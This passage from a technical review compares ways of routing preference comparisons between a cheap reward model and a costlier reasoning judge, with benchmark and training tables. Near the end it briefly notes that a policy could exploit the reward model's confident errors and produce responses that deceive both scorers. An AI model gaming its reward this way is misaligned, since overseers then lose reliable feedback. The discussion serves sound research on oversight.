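| C | −1.00 | −1.00 |
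| D | 0.97 | −0.87 |

Routing changes the update from favouring D most to making A and B more likely and D less likely. Response C still comes last, because u was below the threshold and the reward model compared it with D. If C is really better than D, routing has not corrected the reward model's mistake.

### Results on the benchmarks

Xu and colleagues compared their router with one that sends the same number of pairs to R1 but picks them at random. The table gives each router's average accuracy and, in brackets, the share of R1's full advantage over the reward model that the router keeps.

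| Benchmark | Pairs sent to R1 | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2 (38%) | 87.5 (4%) |
| | 24.1% | 90.6 (66%) | 88.2 (18%) |
| | 42.5% | 91.6 (86%) | 89.1 (36%) |
| | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| | 10.7% | 71.6 (18%) | 70.0 (10%) |
| | 26.7% | 76.6 (43%) | 73.5 (27%) |
| | 44.1% | 81.9 (69%) | 77.1 (45%) |
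| | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, the router keeps 86% of the gain with 42.5% of the judge calls. On RM-Bench, it keeps 69% with 44.1% of the calls. Random routing should keep a share of the gain roughly equal to the share of pairs sent, and it comes close in most rows. Routing by uncertainty clearly works better than random routing, but the benefit is larger on RewardBench. When about a tenth of the pairs are sent, the router keeps four times its proportional share of the gain on RewardBench and less than twice on RM-Bench.

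The combination did better than either scorer alone in one category, RewardBench's ordinary chat. With 42.5% of pairs sent to R1, it scored 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for the reward model and 95.5% for R1. This can happen when the two scorers make different mistakes, although a gap of this size in a single category could be chance.

Counting only calls slightly overstates the router's advantage, because R1 takes longer on the pairs the router selects. Xu and colleagues also recorded total running times. On RewardBench, uncertainty-based routing reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing reached 89.1% in 541 seconds with many more calls. The 540-second run looks unusually slow. The next run sent 551 more pairs and took only 69 seconds longer, although at the provider's limit of 200 requests per minute, 551 requests should take at least 165 seconds. A few very long judgements may have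 delayed the 540-second run, in which case the router's real lead at equal time is larger than 1.5 points.

RM-Bench has no such match, but interpolating between the recorded times gives routing by uncertainty a lead of about 2 points at equal time, compared with 3 to 5 points at an equal number of calls.

These gains also depend on the reward model being weak. The Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 is more accurate than R1 on RM-Bench as a whole, so sending its uncertain pairs to R1 would help only if R1 were better on those pairs. Xu and colleagues assume that the judge is stronger than the reward model wherever u is high, so their rule doesn't account for the judge's accuracy.

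### Results in training

The team then used each router to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. AlpacaEval, like Arena-Hard, measures how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answers to those of a fixed model, here a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length. MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10.

| Scoring during training | Pairs sent to R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
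|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 24.5 | 22.31 | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1 | 25.40 | 7.65 |
| Chosen by uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.28 | 7.65 |
| | 9.0% | 28.9 | 26.34 | 7.63 |
| | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.45 | 7.71 |
| Chosen at random | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.70 | 7.71 |
| | 9.3% | 27.7 | 25.14 | 7.41 |
| | 17.5% | 28.5 | 25.98 | 7.45 |

Training with the reward model alone raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.6 points. Sending the uncertain pairs to R1, 18.3% of the total, added another 1.7 points, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs added 0.4. On AlpacaEval, routing by uncertainty added 1.05 points and random routing added 0.58.

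These differences are small compared with the uncertainty of the measurements. The Arena-Hard interval runs from 26.2 to 29.7 for the policy trained without R1, and from 27.6 to 31.7 for the best routed one. Xu and colleagues ran the AlpacaEval evaluation three times but report no repeated training runs, so we don't know how much two runs with the same settings would differ. One result suggests the difference could be large. The policy trained with a random 6.4% of pairs sent to the judge scored 1.6 points below the one trained with no judge, a drop almost as large as the router's best gain. Replacing a few of the reward model's scores with those of a more accurate judge should not do that much harm, so the drop may be noise.

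The uncertainty-based router beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which is more encouraging than any single difference. But the two benchmarks test the same policies, so this amounts to three comparisons, not six. If the routers were equally good, all three would favour the uncertainty-based one by chance about one time in eight. The MT-Bench results are mixed.

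Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy with R1 judging every pair, so we can't calculate what share of the possible training gain the router keeps, although we can for the benchmarks. The full gain might be much larger than 1.7 points, or sending more pairs to R1 might add nothing.

The training prompts also seem to have been fairly familiar to the reward model. At a threshold of 1.30, the router sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs to R1, but only 9.0% of pairs during training. This is unsurprising because the reward model and the policy both started from Llama 3.1 8B, and the prompts were general instructions. The experiment therefore did little to test R1's ability to handle unfamiliar material, which is the reason for using it.

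Routing made the strong judge, R1, practical to use in training. The router sent it about 100 to 280 pairs per update, which take 30 to 84 seconds under the provider's rate limit. Sending every pair would take nearly eight minutes.

### Learning when reasoning helps

A router can also learn from examples when to use the judge that needs more compute. Zhang and colleagues built RACER, a router that chooses between the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of a single judge. It predicts from the text of a comparison whether reasoning is likely to be worth the extra compute, without estimating uncertainty.

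To collect training data, the team had the judge evaluate about 40,000 comparisons both with and without reasoning. Half came from a general preference data set and half from mathematics and code. The team recorded whether each verdict was correct and how many tokens it used. An embedding model turned the prompt and the two responses into lists of numbers, and a small neural network learned to convert these into a probability of switching reasoning on.

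The developer sets a budget for the average cost, measured as a multiple of the cost without reasoning. Training maximises accuracy within this budget by putting a price on tokens. The price rises while the router is overspending and falls while it is underspending. At a given price, reasoning is worthwhile if

increase in the probability of a correct verdict > price × extra cost.

Suppose reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of a correct verdict by at least 0.02 for each extra unit of computation. On a mathematics problem, reasoning might raise that probability from 60% to 85% and use 5 extra units. The gain of 0.25 exceeds the required 0.10, so the router should choose reasoning. On a safety question, reasoning might raise the probability from 90% to 92% and use 3 extra units. The gain of 0.02 is below the required 0.06, so the router should choose an immediate verdict.

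The calculation can go wrong if new comparisons differ from those in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimise for the worst case among all reweightings of the training data within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the original. In practice, each example gets a weight:

weight for accuracy ∝ exp((average reward − reward) / T),
weight for cost ∝ exp((cost − average cost) / T).

The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and T controls the strength of the correction. With T = 1, a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a correct one. Examples that use many tokens likewise count more towards the budget. This weighting prepares the router for data on which the judge makes more mistakes or needs longer reasoning.

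Zhang and colleagues tested these two protections separately. They trained one router on general instructions, where reasoning cost 11.2 times as much as an immediate verdict, and tested it on data where the ratio was 4.7. It easily stayed within budget, and the weighting for accuracy helped it use that budget better. They trained another router on safety prompts, where the ratio was 3.4, and tested it on the same data. The weighting for cost kept this router within budget but reduced its accuracy somewhat, while routers without that weighting risked overspending.

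A developer therefore has to guess whether future comparisons will take more or less compute to judge than those in the training data. The team switched off the weighting for compute in the main benchmark tests, so those results don't test that half of the protection.

The clearest results come from the Llama pair, where the reasoning mode is a version of Llama trained on R1's outputs. The test data combine JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, none of which were used to train the router. Random routing uses reasoning for the same proportion of comparisons as the trained router does.

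| Budget | Router: accuracy | Router: cost | Random: accuracy | Random: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 2.0 | 79.4 | 2.05 | 73.0 | 2.44 |
| 2.5 | 80.4 | 2.45 | 75.0 | 2.88 |
| 3.0 | 80.9 | 2.89 | 76.1 | 3.15 |
| 3.5 | 80.8 | 3.20 | 77.0 | 3.39 |
| Always reason | 79.9 | 4.12 | – | – |

With a budget of 2, the router keeps 96% of the gain from reasoning while using 34% of the extra tokens. It also uses fewer tokens than random routing at the same rate of reasoning, so it must be selecting comparisons on which reasoning is short. By contrast, the pairs that Xu and colleagues' router sends to R1 take it longer than average to judge. A rule based only on uncertainty can't weigh a likely correction against the length of the judgement.

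The team also tested three existing routing methods with Qwen3 judges and a budget of 4. RACER was 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate than the best of them at each model size. With the 4B judge, RACER scored 85.8% and the best existing method scored 84.7%, using the same amount of the budget. RACER's lead is less clear with the 8B judge because it used more of the budget, scoring 90.0% with 3.9 while the best existing method scored 88.9% with 3.4. These scores are averages over 10 repetitions, so chance affects them less than it affects the results of Xu and colleagues' training runs.

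The comparison with a reward model is limited, partly because the compute figures include the judge's tokens but not the four-billion-parameter embedding model, which has to read every comparison. The option that uses less compute is also a judge that writes a short explanation, so it is still much slower than a scalar reward model. Zhang and colleagues did not use RACER to train a policy.

### Fast and slow verdicts in one model

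Later routers put both kinds of verdict in one model, so a developer does not have to host a large judge as well. The model described in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* first gives an immediate verdict, A or B, as a single token. The program then checks two measures of confidence:

- the gap between the probabilities of A and B
- how little probability goes to tokens other than A and B.

If both are below their thresholds, the program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model reasons before giving a new verdict. Each threshold is the average value for training examples that the model judged correctly. The results below are for the version based on Qwen3-8B.

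| Benchmark | Always fast | Always reasoning | Combined | Tokens saved by combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6% |

Combining the modes barely reduces accuracy, but it saves much less than Xu and colleagues' router because the model still reasons through 61% of comparisons. The average time per comparison fell by 44% on RewardBench but by less than 10% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where few immediate verdicts had high enough confidence to be used without reasoning.

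The combined model scores 6 points higher on RM-Bench than Xu and colleagues' router does when it sends 44.1% of pairs to R1. Most of the gap comes from a better low-compute scorer, which reduces the need for a strong judge, rather than from routing. The combined model's immediate verdicts alone reach 80.3%, compared with 68.0% for the older reward model, and it starts from a newer base model.

The method in *Reason Only When Needed* uses agreement instead of confidence to decide when to reason. The model writes five short answers in parallel and reasons only if fewer than four of them agree. On MATH, this let it skip reasoning for 58% of problems. The reported savings are inconsistent. The text gives reductions of 62% in waiting time and 49% in computation, but in the accompanying measurements waiting time falls from 3.4 seconds to 2.2 (35%) and computation from 23.4 trillion operations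 to 15.7 trillion (33%). The savings were also measured on solving mathematics problems rather than comparing responses. Agreement may be a poor signal for judging, because a judge can make the same mistake every time, as Jayarao and colleagues' experiment with repeated verdicts suggested.

### Confident errors

A router of this kind can't correct mistakes that the fast scorer makes confidently. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* is unusual in counting such mistakes. On 14,632 comparisons, reasoning would have corrected 1,523 wrong immediate verdicts. The router sent 1,459 of these (95.8%) for reasoning and missed 64. Sending the same proportion of comparisons at random would have caught about 61%. A separate breakdown by benchmark adds up to 1,803 correctable errors instead of 1,523, so the exact rate is doubtful.

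Sending a comparison to the reasoning judge can also make the verdict worse. In the same breakdown, the immediate verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong in 860 cases. Always picking the better of the two verdicts would give 90.3% on JudgeBench, compared with the router's 73.0%. That ceiling is generous, though, because even two judges guessing independently would reach 75% if the better verdict were always picked.

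Xu and colleagues did not count confident errors, but their results by style suggest where these errors occur. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style. When the router sent 44.1% of all pairs to R1, its accuracy varied as follows.

| RM-Bench pairs | Reward model only | With routing | All sent to R1 | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94% |
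| Normal | 72.0 | 86.9 | 91.3 | 77% |
| Hard | 44.9 | 65.3 | 78.9 | 60% |

The router keeps nearly all of the gain on easy pairs but much less on hard pairs, which account for about three-quarters of the total gain it misses. We would expect this if the reward model had learned to favour elaborate answers. Its training data may contain many long, formatted answers, so u can stay low even when the verdict is wrong. Distance from the training data indicates whether the model was trained on similar comparisons, but not whether it learned the right criteria from them.

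The same weakness could be more serious in training. If the reward model overrates responses that resemble its training data, they aren't sent to R1, and the policy keeps producing more of them. A low rate of confident errors on a benchmark is therefore only weak evidence that the method will work well in training.

Routing offers some protection when the policy starts writing unfamiliar text, because the reward model's uncertainty should rise and the program should send more pairs to the judge. This also makes the run slower and more expensive. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep the number of requests within the provider's limit. But if the threshold goes up because the policy is writing stranger text, the reward model scores more of the uncertain comparisons that are meant to go to the judge.

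They also suggest training the reward model further on the pairs the judge has decided, or sending the most uncertain pairs to people. Both would help with unfamiliar comparisons, but neither addresses the reward model's confident errors, since the router selects only uncertain pairs. A developer could look for confident errors by also sending the judge a small random sample of the pairs below the uncertainty threshold. If the judge agreed with the reward model on all pairs in a sample of 300, the true rate of disagreement would probably be below 1%. In a run with 117,000 pairs, this check would add less than 0.3% to the number of comparisons. It would not reveal mistakes that the judge shares with the reward model, including responses that deceive both.
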